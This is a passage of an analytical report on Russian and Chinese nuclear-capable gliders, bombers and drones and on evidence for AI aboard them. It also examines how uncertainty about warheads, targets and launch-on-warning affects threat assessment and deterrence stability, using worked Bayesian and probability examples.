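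The H-20 is probably still in development and years from service. The Pentagon's December 2025 report does not mention it, but this is weak evidence of trouble because the report also omits the DF-61, an intercontinental missile that China had paraded three months earlier. *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up* (Altman, 2026) reports that former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall, asked about the H-20 in December, had nothing to add to public documents.

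### A claim about AI and its footnote

The executive summary of Saalman's survey states without hedging what China "has integrated" in its bombers as well as its gliders. For the H-6N and H-20 bombers, it lists decision making and situational awareness. Because the heading is about AI, a reader would conclude that both bombers have AI on board.

The summary says "has", but the body of the survey is much more cautious. It says the two bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion", in the form of software that suggests decisions, speeds them up, or merges data from several sensors. It adds that AI could help the H-20 stay hidden. The chapter's introduction says it covers the systems with the strongest potential for AI, so the passage is about what would be useful or likely.

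The passage's only footnote follows the sentence about the H-20's stealth. It cites *China’s New H-20 Bomber Has a Message for the U.S. Air Force*, an article on the defence commentary site 19FortyFive. The article does not report any AI aboard the H-20 and never mentions the H-6N. It refers to machine learning once, in a remark that people still matter despite the spread of such technologies. Its only other mention of AI is in a caption stating that AI helped create the picture of the bomber.

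The article isn't reliable about the aircraft either. It describes recent photographs of a three-engine bomber that resembles an enlarged American fighter. That sounds like the J-36, a tailless Chinese combat aircraft that appeared in December 2024, so the article has probably mistaken the J-36 for the bomber.

Some indirect evidence in Saalman's survey makes it plausible that Chinese bombers use machine learning, or will. A Chinese state missile company began work in 2015 on recognising targets with neural networks, and the army has bought machine-learning software for decision making. But these examples concern radars and offices on the ground. Engineers have also merged sensor data with fixed formulas since the 1960s, so a bomber could have excellent situational awareness without any machine learning.

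It is therefore fair to say that the H-6N may have AI. The same statement about the H-20 is not very informative, because no official source has confirmed that the aircraft has flown. The evidence for these Chinese bombers is weaker than for Russia's Tu-22M3M, which a general has at least publicly claimed has AI.

The survey's discussion of the GJ-11 drone has the same weakness. It describes the drone as a test model in which AI "can enhance" autonomous operation, stealth and situational awareness, but the article it cites, from The Aviationist (2024), doesn't mention AI. The article covers sightings of the aircraft in flight, mock-ups at test sites and a computer graphic from state television.

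### The GJ-11 and the larger flying wings

The GJ-11 is a stealthy flying wing that China first paraded in 2019. A Chinese commentator puts its take-off weight at more than 10 tonnes, according to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026). Three GJ-11s spent several weeks at Shigatse air base in Tibet in August and September 2025. TWZ's *China’s Stealth Sharp Sword Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles Deployed To Operational Airbase* suggests this may have been an operational test. Two months later the air force released a film of a GJ-11 in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D, which jams enemy radars. The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) notes that these were the first pictures of the real aircraft flying together. Chinese state media said the film revealed that the drone had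 entered service.

Air Data News could not tell from the footage whether the drone was flying itself or following commands from the ground. State television partly answered this a year later, when it reported the GJ-11's first live-fire strike. Operators control the entire flight from a cabin on the ground, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). A flying wing without a tail needs a computer to keep it steady, so the operators must be giving instructions to an autopilot. Software may also help the drone hold its place in a formation. Ordinary automation could handle all of these tasks, and China has not shown a GJ-11 choosing its own target or continuing an attack after losing contact.

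Teaming with crewed aircraft is further along than independent flight. In 2022 state television broadcast a graphic of a two-seat J-20 accompanied by three GJ-11s, though The Aviationist warned that this might be only an artist's idea. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by November 2026 China was openly promoting the drone's teamwork with J-16 and J-20 fighters. A drone could fly ahead to attack air-defence radars while the fighters stay out of range. Chinese media have not explained whether a fighter's crew can direct the drone or only fly beside it.

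The GJ-11's known weapons are conventional. State television lists its missions as air strikes and the suppression of air defences. The GJ-11 shown at a 2021 air show had two open bays, each holding several guided bombs. A naval version, the GJ-21, will probably fly from the assault ship Sichuan, according to The Aviationist (2025).

China is also testing two much larger flying-wing drones, one of them as big as the American B-2 bomber. Both emerged in 2025, and the Chinese air force has not acknowledged either. Kendall told Altman that they might be for reconnaissance, perhaps with some ability to strike, but said he was "a little mystified" about their purpose. Another flying-wing drone, the CH-7, flew in public view for the first time in 2025, according to TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows*.

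Neither Chinese state media nor any of these Western accounts describes a nuclear mission for the drones. Kristensen and colleagues do not mention them in their survey of China's nuclear forces. Saalman lists the GJ-11 among "nuclear and nuclear-related" systems, but explains that unmanned aircraft could affect nuclear forces through surveillance, disruption or attack. A drone that bombs an enemy's missile launchers with conventional weapons would fit that description.

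A GJ-11 could carry the weight of a nuclear weapon, since the American B61 bomb weighs little more than 300 kilograms. But the JL-1 is far too large for its bays, and if Kristensen and colleagues are right that China has no nuclear bombs or nuclear cruise missiles, China would have to build a new weapon for the aircraft.

### Nuclear weapons on aircraft without a crew

A nuclear cruise missile is already a small unmanned aircraft. Governments accept it because it launches only after someone has ordered an attack, whereas an unmanned bomber could take off armed without such an order.

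The main attraction is endurance. Suppose a country wants one armed aircraft in the air near its patrol area at all times, so that a surprise attack on its bases cannot destroy them all. The number of aircraft it needs is

n = (E + M) / (E − 2T)

where E is the length of each flight, M the time on the ground between flights and T the time it takes to reach the patrol area. If a crewed bomber flies for 12 hours, needs 12 hours on the ground and takes 2 hours to get there, the country needs three. A drone that flies for 36 hours brings the average down to 1.5. If the drone also needs three times as long on the ground, however, the figure is 2.25 and half of the saving disappears. Crews can fly for longer than 12 hours, and American B-2 pilots have flown missions of more than 40, but they can't do that day after day.

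A drone also doesn't have to return. On a one-way mission it could reach targets about twice as far away, and leaders might be more willing to send it against heavy defences. This is an advantage for a country that expects to retaliate after its bases are destroyed, but a ballistic missile doesn't have to return either, and it arrives much sooner.

However, aircraft carrying nuclear weapons can crash. In 1966 an American bomber collided with its tanker and dropped four hydrogen bombs on and around the Spanish village of Palomares, and two of them scattered plutonium. After another crash in Greenland two years later, the United States stopped routine bomber patrols with nuclear weapons. Both bombers had crews, so having a crew does not guarantee safety. But armed drones kept in the air for longer have more chances to crash, and nobody is on board to deal with an unexpected fault.

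The capture of a nuclear-armed drone may be worse. In 2011 Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone largely intact. Locks on a nuclear weapon might stop a captor from detonating it, but they would not stop the captor from studying the design or removing the plutonium.

An enemy can use jamming to defeat a drone programmed to turn back whenever it loses its link, but a drone programmed to carry on may miss a recall order. Poseidon presents the same dilemma, though it is much harder to contact underwater than an aircraft is in flight. A bomber crew can lose contact too, but it can check a suspicious order against codes, compare what it hears with what it sees, and refuse to go on.

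These objections are especially strong for China, which is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, in central facilities under the Central Military Commission. A drone's endurance is of little use if its warhead is in a tunnel hundreds of kilometres away. The Commission would have to release weapons to the air force in peacetime, which Kristensen and colleagues think unlikely for any service after Xi Jinping's purge of military leaders. The GJ-11's control cabin makes the problem worse. China designed the cabin to be carried to the front line by transport aircraft, which is useful in a conventional war but would put control of a nuclear weapon in a portable room near the fighting.

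A drone has no pilot who could defect or attack without orders, which a leader who distrusts his officers might see as an advantage. But its operators on the ground, or anyone who broke into its control link, could still misuse it. Storing the warhead separately from the aircraft protects against pilots, operators and intruders.

China's practice could change. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese missile submarines already carry warheads on patrol, although nobody has confirmed it. China is also moving towards launch on warning, which requires some weapons to be ready at all times. Even then, if the air force wanted armed aircraft on alert, it could start with the H-6N, which already has a nuclear missile, a prepared base and a crew.

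## How uncertain payloads complicate threat assessment

Governments have made the payloads of some of these weapons clear but left others open. The table lists declared and assessed payloads as of late 2026. A declared payload is what the owner's government or state media have announced, and an assessed payload is what the public evidence best supports. The last column rates confidence in the assessed payload, not in the AI.

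| Weapon | Status | Declared payload | Assessed payload | Evidence of AI on board | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | In service | Nuclear | Nuclear | None public | High |
| Poseidon | In testing | Nuclear, though Putin also mentioned conventional warheads in 2018 | Nuclear | Needs autonomy; no sign of machine learning | High |
| Tu-22M3M | Two reportedly delivered | Nuclear or conventional | Nuclear or conventional | One general's remark | High |
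| Tu-160M | A few delivered | Nuclear or conventional | Nuclear or conventional | Inferred from electronics like the Tu-22M3M's | High |
| PAK DA | First prototype in assembly in March | Missiles, warheads unspecified | Nuclear or conventional | Officials' plans | Medium |
| Okhotnik | In testing | No nuclear role announced | Conventional | An analyst's account of Russian plans | Medium |
| DF-17 | In service | Conventional | Conventional | Research papers, none tied to the missile | Fairly high |
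| DF-27 | Probably in service | No clear statement | Conventional, perhaps with a nuclear variant | Research papers, none tied to the missile | Low |
| Orbital glider | Tested in 2021 | China denies it was a weapon | Nuclear | None public | Medium |
| AJX002 | On parade in 2025 | Mines | Conventional | None public | Fairly high |
| 40-metre drones | In testing | No statement | Probably conventional | An analyst's inference | Low |
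| H-6N | In service | Nuclear | Nuclear, perhaps also conventional | An analyst's "may have" | High |
| H-20 | In development | No official statement | Nuclear or conventional | An analyst's "may have" | Medium |
| GJ-11 | In service | Conventional | Conventional | None public; operators control the flight | Fairly high |

Confidence ratings are highest for weapons that a state has assigned to its nuclear forces or shown in the nuclear part of a parade. For the Russian bombers, though, a high rating means only that analysts agree the type can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. It doesn't show which of them a particular aircraft is carrying. The AI column doesn't help identify a payload either, since a neural network would steer a nuclear glider and a conventional one in the same way.

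### Warhead, target, plans and machine control

An observer who detects one of these weapons moving may not know which warhead it carries, what its target is, what role its owner plans for that type of weapon, or how much of the attack a machine decides. Evidence about one of these unknowns rarely resolves another. The warhead can change fastest, because ground crews can rearm a bomber in hours.

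A missile's target can matter as much as its warhead. A conventional strike on a fuel depot is an ordinary act of war, but the same missile could hit nuclear launchers or a command post. Gliders make the target harder to predict. Tracy and Wright estimate that a glider could swerve by up to 200 kilometres even late in its flight, and an area that wide can contain both an ordinary airfield and a nuclear base.

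A state's plans are even harder to observe. Saalman wrote in *Impact Of AI On Nuclear Deterrence*, the 2020 article as reprinted on the website Eurasia Review, that China's gliders and unmanned vehicles were thought to be conventional but could become nuclear platforms. Nothing that exists today can disprove this forecast. Evidence for it would have to come from preparations such as a new warhead store or nuclear training for a unit.

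Saalman also warned that unmanned platforms might select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The other side would then also have to work out who is responsible for a platform's actions. An unmanned aircraft that crosses a border may be following orders, or it may have lost contact with its operators, as Russia's Okhotnik apparently did over Ukraine in 2024. Its owner could phone to say, perhaps truthfully, that it carries no nuclear weapon and will not attack, but the other side could not rely on the second assurance if the owner no longer controlled the aircraft.

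### Telling warheads apart before launch

Most of the public argument about misidentified warheads has concerned missiles already in flight. Acton (2020) argues in *Is It a Nuke?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the time before launch is more dangerous. Once a missile is in flight, leaders have a few minutes and little choice except to fire back or wait. But a mobile launcher can stay in the field for weeks before firing its missile, which gives the other side time to consider many responses short of nuclear use. Leaders are more likely to choose one of these because it is less extreme.

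Acton calls mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one a false positive, and the reverse a false negative. A false negative adds little danger after launch, because the nuclear explosion would drive any escalation. Before launch, it could lead a government to attack something it would otherwise have left alone.

To identify a warhead, intelligence analysts have to know whether the state has built a nuclear warhead for that type of missile. They also have to tell the nuclear version from its lookalikes and, if the missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, find out which one the crew has loaded. Warheads are small and easy to hide, so the most reliable method is to track each launcher continuously from the moment it receives one. Continuous tracking is very hard in a war, when each side may attack the other's satellites, and camouflage that worked only occasionally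 would be enough to interrupt it.

Analysts have misjudged payloads even in peacetime. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped two nearly identical types of cruise missile to Cuba, one conventional and one nuclear. American spy planes photographed the conventional type at four sites. The nuclear type, which came with about eighty warheads, was still in crates, and analysts assumed the crates held more conventional missiles. The US military then planned an invasion without knowing about those warheads.

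In 1978 it was unclear whether new MiG-23 aircraft in Cuba were an export model or one that Soviet forces used for nuclear missions. The two models differed in engine parts and weapon fittings that didn't show in aerial photographs. The uncertainty lasted until February 1979, when Cuba's military magazine published clear pictures, probably on Soviet instructions. A government may not release such evidence during a crisis.

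### The DF-26, built for either warhead

China designed the DF-26, which has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and colleagues count about 300 launchers and cite a Pentagon figure of 550 missiles. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that China has assigned perhaps 100 nuclear warheads to the force. That many warheads could arm fewer than one in five of the missiles, but about a third of the launchers at any given moment.

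Some sources claim that crews can swap the DF-26's warhead quickly, even with the missile already on its launch vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the need for special hardware, software and personnel limits this. If they are right, only some units can fire nuclear DF-26s, and identifying the unit would help an observer judge whether a missile is nuclear. That wouldn't always be enough, because at least one brigade, the 646th at Korla in western China, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

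The older DF-21's payload was easier to identify because its nuclear version, the DF-21A, looks different from the conventional ones in satellite images, and China has generally kept nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades. To estimate whether brigades might mix in a crisis, Acton used a 1991 treaty that confined Soviet mobile missiles to areas equivalent to a circle with a radius of 200 kilometres. If Chinese launchers roam equally far, brigades less than 400 kilometres apart could mix. In 2020 Acton found only one pair that might, the 611th and 612th. The 611th has since received DF-26s, so it may now be hard to tell whether its missiles are nuclear or conventional even if the brigades stay apart.

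No one has yet had to judge during a war whether a DF-26 missile is carrying a nuclear or conventional warhead. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American intelligence mistaking conventional DF-26s for nuclear ones during a conflict with China. Washington would then wrongly believe that Beijing had made a major escalation.

### The Oreshnik, fired at Ukraine

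On 21 November 2024 Russia fired an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range ballistic missile with at least six re-entry vehicles, and the Pentagon says Russia could refit it with nuclear warheads. Putin said the missile had a non-nuclear warhead, while Kyiv at first called it an intercontinental missile, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Russia says notified US before firing hypersonic missile at Ukraine* (2024). Janes reported that Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh attributed the disagreement to the similar flight paths of intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles. Russia's intercontinental missiles are nuclear weapons, so the misidentification made the strike look closer to a nuclear attack than it was.

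Russia gave Washington about 30 minutes' notice of the Oreshnik launch. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia's nuclear risk reduction centre had sent the warning automatically, although Russia was not obliged to announce launches of missiles with less than intercontinental range (TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*). Two days later he described the warning as a responsible act (TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*). Russia deserves less credit for an automatic warning than for a deliberate one, but it did not stop the warning from going out.

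The Pentagon confirmed that Russia had notified the United States before launching the Oreshnik missile and said it had not adjusted America's nuclear posture, according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*. The Kyiv Independent reports that the United States had already told Ukraine and its allies that Russia might test such a missile.

This is encouraging, but it was an easy case because Russia fired at a country without nuclear weapons and American intelligence half expected the launch. The notice did not prove what the missile carried, and half an hour was too short to inspect the warhead. Even after the strike, Singh declined to say what type of warhead Russia had used.

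Russia had fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine three times by September 2026, according to *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026). In June, Ukraine's air force warned of another possible launch, according to *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns* (Orlova, 2026). The third strike was in May, so apparently no launch followed the warning.

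Each conventional firing makes it more reasonable to expect that the next one will be conventional, and an attacker could exploit that expectation. Acton notes that before the United States bombed Hiroshima, small groups of B-29 bombers flew practice runs over Japan, partly to get the defenders used to them.

### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Suppose an analyst starts by putting the chance that a certain missile is nuclear at 5 per cent. This starting estimate is the prior. The analyst then notices extra guards around the launcher, a sign that accompanies 80 per cent of nuclear missiles and 20 per cent of conventional ones. All of these numbers are invented for the illustration. The chance that the missile is nuclear is now

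P(nuclear | sign) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, 50 of them nuclear. Extra guards protect 40 of the nuclear missiles and 190 of the 950 conventional ones. Of the 230 missiles with extra guards, 40 are nuclear, so seeing the guards raises the chance that a missile is nuclear from 5% to about 17%, but it is still probably conventional.

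The answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | After the sign | A case where the prior might be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | A Chinese missile in peacetime, with most warheads in storage |
| 5% | 17% | The example above |
| 18% | 47% | A DF-26 chosen at random, if 100 of 550 had nuclear warheads |
| 33% | 66% | A DF-26 launcher chosen at random, if 100 of 300 had nuclear warheads |
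| 50% | 80% | An analyst with no information who treats both warheads as equally likely |

Two competent, honest analysts could look at the same photograph, and one might estimate a 4 per cent chance that the weapon is nuclear-armed while the other estimates 80 per cent. More photographs of guards might not bring their estimates closer, because they disagree about how many nuclear warheads the force has and whether crews have fitted them.

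The result also depends on how often the sign appears by mistake. In October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, an American detector picked up radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter. US officials suspected the ship was taking nuclear warheads to Egypt, and their suspicion helped prompt an American nuclear alert. The CIA first told President Nixon that the ship "probably" had warheads on board, but within days called this only a possibility. Tests later showed that the detector often registered radiation where there was none. Acton concludes that the shipment probably never happened.

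A planner who accepts the figure of 17 per cent may still prepare for a nuclear weapon. If a false alarm costs A and a missed nuclear weapon costs M, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance p satisfies

p > A / (A + M)

If missing a nuclear weapon would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a planner should prepare for a nuclear strike when the chance that the missile is nuclear exceeds one in 21, or just under 5 per cent. At 17 per cent the planner should therefore prepare, even though the missile is probably conventional.

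Leaders rarely do this arithmetic, but they often reach the same conclusion. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that if the Soviet missiles on the island were nuclear-armed, "you must assume" that the aircraft were too. He included the MiG-21 fighters, although there was hardly any evidence that they carried nuclear weapons. President Kennedy correctly thought the MiG-21s probably had ordinary bombs.

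The cautious assumption differs from one decision to the next. A commander deciding whether to disperse troops loses little by assuming that a missile is nuclear. But if a president assumes the same and puts nuclear forces on alert, the other side will see the alert and may respond. In another case Acton describes, NATO assumes that Russian cruise missiles are nuclear and ignores them because it doesn't expect Russia to use nuclear weapons, but the missiles are conventional and do serious damage. Leaders could look for a course of action that would be acceptable whichever warhead the missile carried, but Acton finds few precedents for this.

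### How errors enter the estimates

The payloads a weapon could carry do not show which ones its owner plans to use, though people often confuse the two. Acton avoids the term "dual-capable" because many weapons could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, but states give only some of them both missions. The BBC's "nuclear-capable" label for the AJX002 drone can lead readers to assume that China plans to arm it with nuclear weapons. For the drone to have a nuclear role, China would need to build the warhead, train crews to handle it and decide to use the drone that way.

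Repetition also makes claims seem better supported. In April 2020 Acton wrote, on the basis of "reliable media reporting", that at least part of the US intelligence community considered the DF-17 able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. His footnote cites a single article, published in December 2017 in *The Diplomat*, a magazine about Asian affairs. The SIPRI study and the Pentagon report later described the DF-17 in similar terms. Their descriptions may be based on independent judgements, or all three may rely on one intelligence assessment.

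With the invented numbers above, three independent signs would raise a prior of 5 per cent to 77 per cent, but three reports that all repeat one source should raise it only to 17 per cent, as a single report would.

A single claim about AI can also appear to have two separate sources. Saalman's 2020 article is available in full from both the East-West Center and Eurasia Review, so a search for Russia's "AI-equipped missile-carrying bomber" can return both copies. The claim most likely rests on one general's remark at a factory ceremony.

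Most public information about the size of Russia's arsenal comes from the American military, which tends to prefer high estimates of threats, according to Kristensen and colleagues. In 2020 US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, predicted strong growth in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but this had not happened by March 2026. Forecasts about China have also been too high. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s.

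It would be a mistake to discount every official figure. By 2024 the Pentagon's estimate for China had risen to the low 600s of warheads, and independent experts now broadly accept a number of that size. Analysts can also miss a threat because they aren't expecting it. In 1962 they disregarded reports of two Soviet cargo ships with unusually large hatches, riding high in the water on their way to Cuba. A bulky but light cargo, such as missiles, would explain both features.

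### Ambiguity as a deterrent or an economy

Ambiguity may have benefits. If the United States cannot tell nuclear DF-26s from conventional ones, it risks destroying nuclear weapons by accident whenever it attacks the conventional force. This risk is large even if few of the missiles are nuclear. If 18 per cent were nuclear and China had mixed them at random, a strike on ten missiles would hit at least one nuclear missile with a probability of

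1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 86%

An American president might decide to leave all ten alone. Acton adds that people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they don't know, which is a psychological reason to expect restraint.

It is unclear whether China wants this effect. Some Americans suspect it does, but Chinese experts generally deny it, and the separate missile brigades support their denial. Li Bin and Tong Zhao, two Chinese scholars whom Acton quotes, think China did not set out to mix its nuclear and conventional forces but has found the mixture useful and is now reluctant to undo it.

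Cost is a simpler explanation for the ambiguity. A missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead needs only one production line and one type of launcher. The United States saves money in the same way, since every American aircraft with a nuclear mission also has a conventional one. If a country builds an ambiguous weapon mainly to save money, the ambiguity is not a sign of hidden nuclear plans.

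Cost explains the DF-26 and the bombers well, but not why China has said so little about the DF-27's payload, since an announcement would cost almost nothing. The silence could equally be deliberate ambiguity or ordinary military secrecy.

The deterrence argument also has a weakness, because ambiguity deters best when the attacker stays unsure or assumes the missiles are nuclear. Leaders who wrongly become convinced that the missiles are conventional will attack anyway, and may destroy nuclear weapons unintentionally.

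Openness about payloads doesn't always convince the other side. The United States took the B-1B bomber off nuclear missions in 1994 and later modified it so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. In 2017 North Korea still described an exercise with B-1Bs as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", though it may have known that the bombers were no longer nuclear-capable and made the claim for effect.

### Russia's 2024 policy on mass launches

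In November 2024 Russia revised its published nuclear policy in a way that partly bypasses the question of payload. It could now use nuclear weapons in five situations, which Kristensen and colleagues list:

- Russia has reliable data that someone has launched ballistic missiles at it or its allies.
- An enemy uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or Russian forces abroad.
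- An enemy attacks critical state or military infrastructure and so disrupts the response of Russia's nuclear forces.
- A conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus.
- Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones, hypersonic vehicles or other flying weapons that cross its border.

Neither the condition on ballistic missiles nor the one on mass launches in Russia's policy mentions warheads. On paper, Russia would not have to work out whether an incoming glider or drone was nuclear, which radar cannot show. But Russian leaders would still have to decide what counts as "massive", because the policy does not define it.

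Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response. Either the Kremlin has a much larger attack in mind, or it takes the mass-launch condition to allow nuclear use, not require it. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its actual plans. The condition fits what they think is the main purpose of Russia's nuclear signals in general, which is to keep the United States and NATO from intervening in Ukraine.

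It may also reflect a real fear. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a paper for the London think tank RUSI (Kaushal and Dolzikova, 2025), links the changes in Russia's declared policy since 2020 partly to concern that the United States could cripple Russia's nuclear forces with a combination of nuclear and conventional weapons. The attacker would need to destroy only enough warheads to leave Russia unsure that it could still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

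For a government that fears losing its nuclear forces, the target of an attack matters more than the type of warhead. Hundreds of conventional missiles heading for Russia's submarine bases and silos could seem more dangerous than one nuclear missile heading for empty tundra. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have expressed a similar view, saying privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces, despite its pledge never to use them first.

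Unmanned weapons make Russia's mass-launch condition easier to meet. Drones are cheap enough to launch by the hundred, so even an attacker without nuclear weapons could technically meet it.

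## Effects on deterrence stability

Russia and China say their new weapons strengthen stability by preserving their ability to retaliate. Many American officials consider the same weapons destabilizing. Either could be right, because a technology's effect depends on how a country deploys it. Christopher Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, gives the example of missiles with several warheads each. The other side has much more reason to strike first if these missiles are in silos, where one or two warheads can destroy many, than if they are on submarines that nobody can find.

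Russia's Avangard glider seems to give either side little added incentive to strike first. Each converted SS-19 missile used to carry six warheads and now carries one glider, so an attacker would gain less by destroying its silo. Twelve gliders are also far too few to disarm the United States.

### Retaliation that missile defence cannot stop

The argument for stability is that a weapon that can evade missile defences makes a first strike pointless, because retaliation would still get through. *Nuclear-Armed Hypersonic Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence* (2020), an article in a US Air Force journal, predicts that such weapons will make relations among the global nuclear powers more stable, after a tense transition. It predicts the opposite for regional nuclear powers.

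In March 2018, Putin warned that American defences would eventually be able to intercept all of Russia's missiles if Russia did nothing. Chyba describes a similar worry in China. The United States has given both countries some grounds for concern, since its 2019 Missile Defense Review stated that American defences must address advanced Russian and Chinese weapons as well as North Korean and Iranian missiles.

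The usual reply is that ordinary missiles can already get through. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, which have hit a little over half of their targets in tests. Suppose that four interceptors shoot at each warhead and that each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting. The 44 interceptors can then engage 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all of them is

(1 − 0.45⁴)¹¹ ≈ 63%

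This is generous to the defence, because it ignores decoys and assumes that one miss doesn't make the next more likely.

Russia has about 1,600 warheads on submarines and land-based missiles. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of them, about 80 would be left, seven times as many as American interceptors could engage, so Avangard adds little to Russia's ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China's intercontinental missiles may be able to deliver a little over 400 assigned warheads, and the same losses would leave only about 20. The argument that gliders stabilise deterrence is therefore stronger for a Chinese orbital glider than for Avangard, at least while American defences stay small.

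Neither gliders nor the Poseidon underwater drone need AI to avoid missile-defence interceptors, because gliders fly low and Poseidon stays under water. Software that learned evasive manoeuvres would matter mainly against defences around the target.

Gliders may affect regional wars more than intercontinental deterrence. In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, Krause, Peh and Warren expect Chinese hypersonic weapons to weaken American missile defences in the Pacific, which would make it harder for the United States to protect its allies and control escalation. The DF-17 can do this with a conventional warhead. If Chinese leaders became confident that they could disable American bases in the first hours of a war over Taiwan, they might be more willing to risk one, and it could become nuclear.

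### China and launch on warning

If new weapons shorten the warning of an attack or make it harder to interpret, more countries may adopt launch on warning, and a false alarm could then start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a malfunction and told his superiors so, as Michael Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A system built for speed leaves less room for that kind of judgement.

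The Pentagon believes that China intends to adopt launch on warning, which the Chinese call "early warning counterstrike". Kristensen and colleagues cite as evidence that China is building about 350 new silos, most of them for solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly, and that it probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. China is also developing warning systems on the ground and in aircraft, and its missile force practises launching in response to warning of a nuclear strike.

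Chinese sources described a November 2021 drill in which a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to launch their own missile on the spot, before the enemy's arrived.

Kristensen and colleagues accept that China is practising for such a situation but don't think this proves a change of policy. The account of the drill did not say whether the battalion was nuclear or conventional. For decades China has had missiles that it would arm in a crisis and try to launch before an attack destroyed them. The ability to launch quickly could also be useful to a country that planned to disperse its forces and wait, and the satellites might one day support a missile defence system.

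The drill is also weak evidence because it may not have simulated a nuclear launch. Analysts describe six stages of alert in China's nuclear forces, ending with a formal launch order from the Central Military Commission. A battalion commander who decides to fire within five minutes is acting more like the head of a conventional unit, unless the exercise assumed that the order had already arrived. The satellites and silos are better evidence, and together they suggest that China at least wants the option of launching on warning. It could hardly use that option at short notice, though, while nearly all its warheads are in storage. China repeated in an official report in April 2026 that its nuclear forces keep a "moderate" level of alert in normal times.

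The disagreement is mostly about intentions. It is also unclear how dangerous a Chinese launch-on-warning policy would be. The United States and Russia can both launch nuclear forces before an attack lands, and both insist that this is stabilising. Petrov's case is a reason to doubt them, and a third country with a new and lightly tested warning system would add to the risk.

Even if China is changing its policy, hypersonic gliders may not be the cause. Chyba cites the analyst Joshua Pollack, who wrote that a perception of shrinking decision time was encouraging China's military to discuss higher alert and continual submarine patrols. But Chyba questions whether gliders would shorten that time. For decades, China has faced American submarines whose warheads can arrive from 4,000 kilometres away in 14 minutes. The glider that Tracy and Wright simulated would need about 13 minutes to cover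 the same distance.

Uncertainty about the target is a better reason to consider gliders destabilizing. Dean Wilkening, another analyst whom Chyba cites, expects this uncertainty to last until the final minutes of flight. If the United States fired conventional gliders at Chinese airfields, leaders in Beijing couldn't rule out an attack on their silos and might launch nuclear missiles while the gliders were still in the air.

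In 2019, the American experts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI-based launch system, citing Avangard and Poseidon among their reasons because such weapons might leave too little time to respond. This premise is weak, since infrared satellites would detect Avangard's rocket soon after launch and American missile submarines at sea could retaliate without any warning. Chyba objects that the proposed system would meet the criteria of normal accident theory, which predicts serious failures in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and too fast for people to intervene.

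The warning problem comes from the glider's speed and manoeuvrability, so a neural network on board would add little to it. AI could have a larger effect inside the warning system, where software that recognised an attack sooner would give leaders more time to think. But, as Horowitz points out, its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large set of real ones.

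### Hunting mobile missiles and submarines

Russia and China hide some of their missiles on mobile launchers and submarines to protect their retaliatory forces. If accurate gliders could destroy the launchers and underwater drones could trail the submarines, a government that expected to lose both might fire first.

The new Russian and Chinese weapons are badly suited to disarming the United States. Krause and colleagues judge that Avangard and Russia's other hypersonic weapons do not significantly improve its ability to strike American nuclear forces or their command system, and that China's hypersonic weapons are poor options for this purpose. American weapons pose more of a threat to Russia's and China's ability to retaliate. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in a SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation, think that concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably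 one reason for China's nuclear build-up. The location of China's new silo fields is consistent with this, since Kristensen and colleagues place them beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

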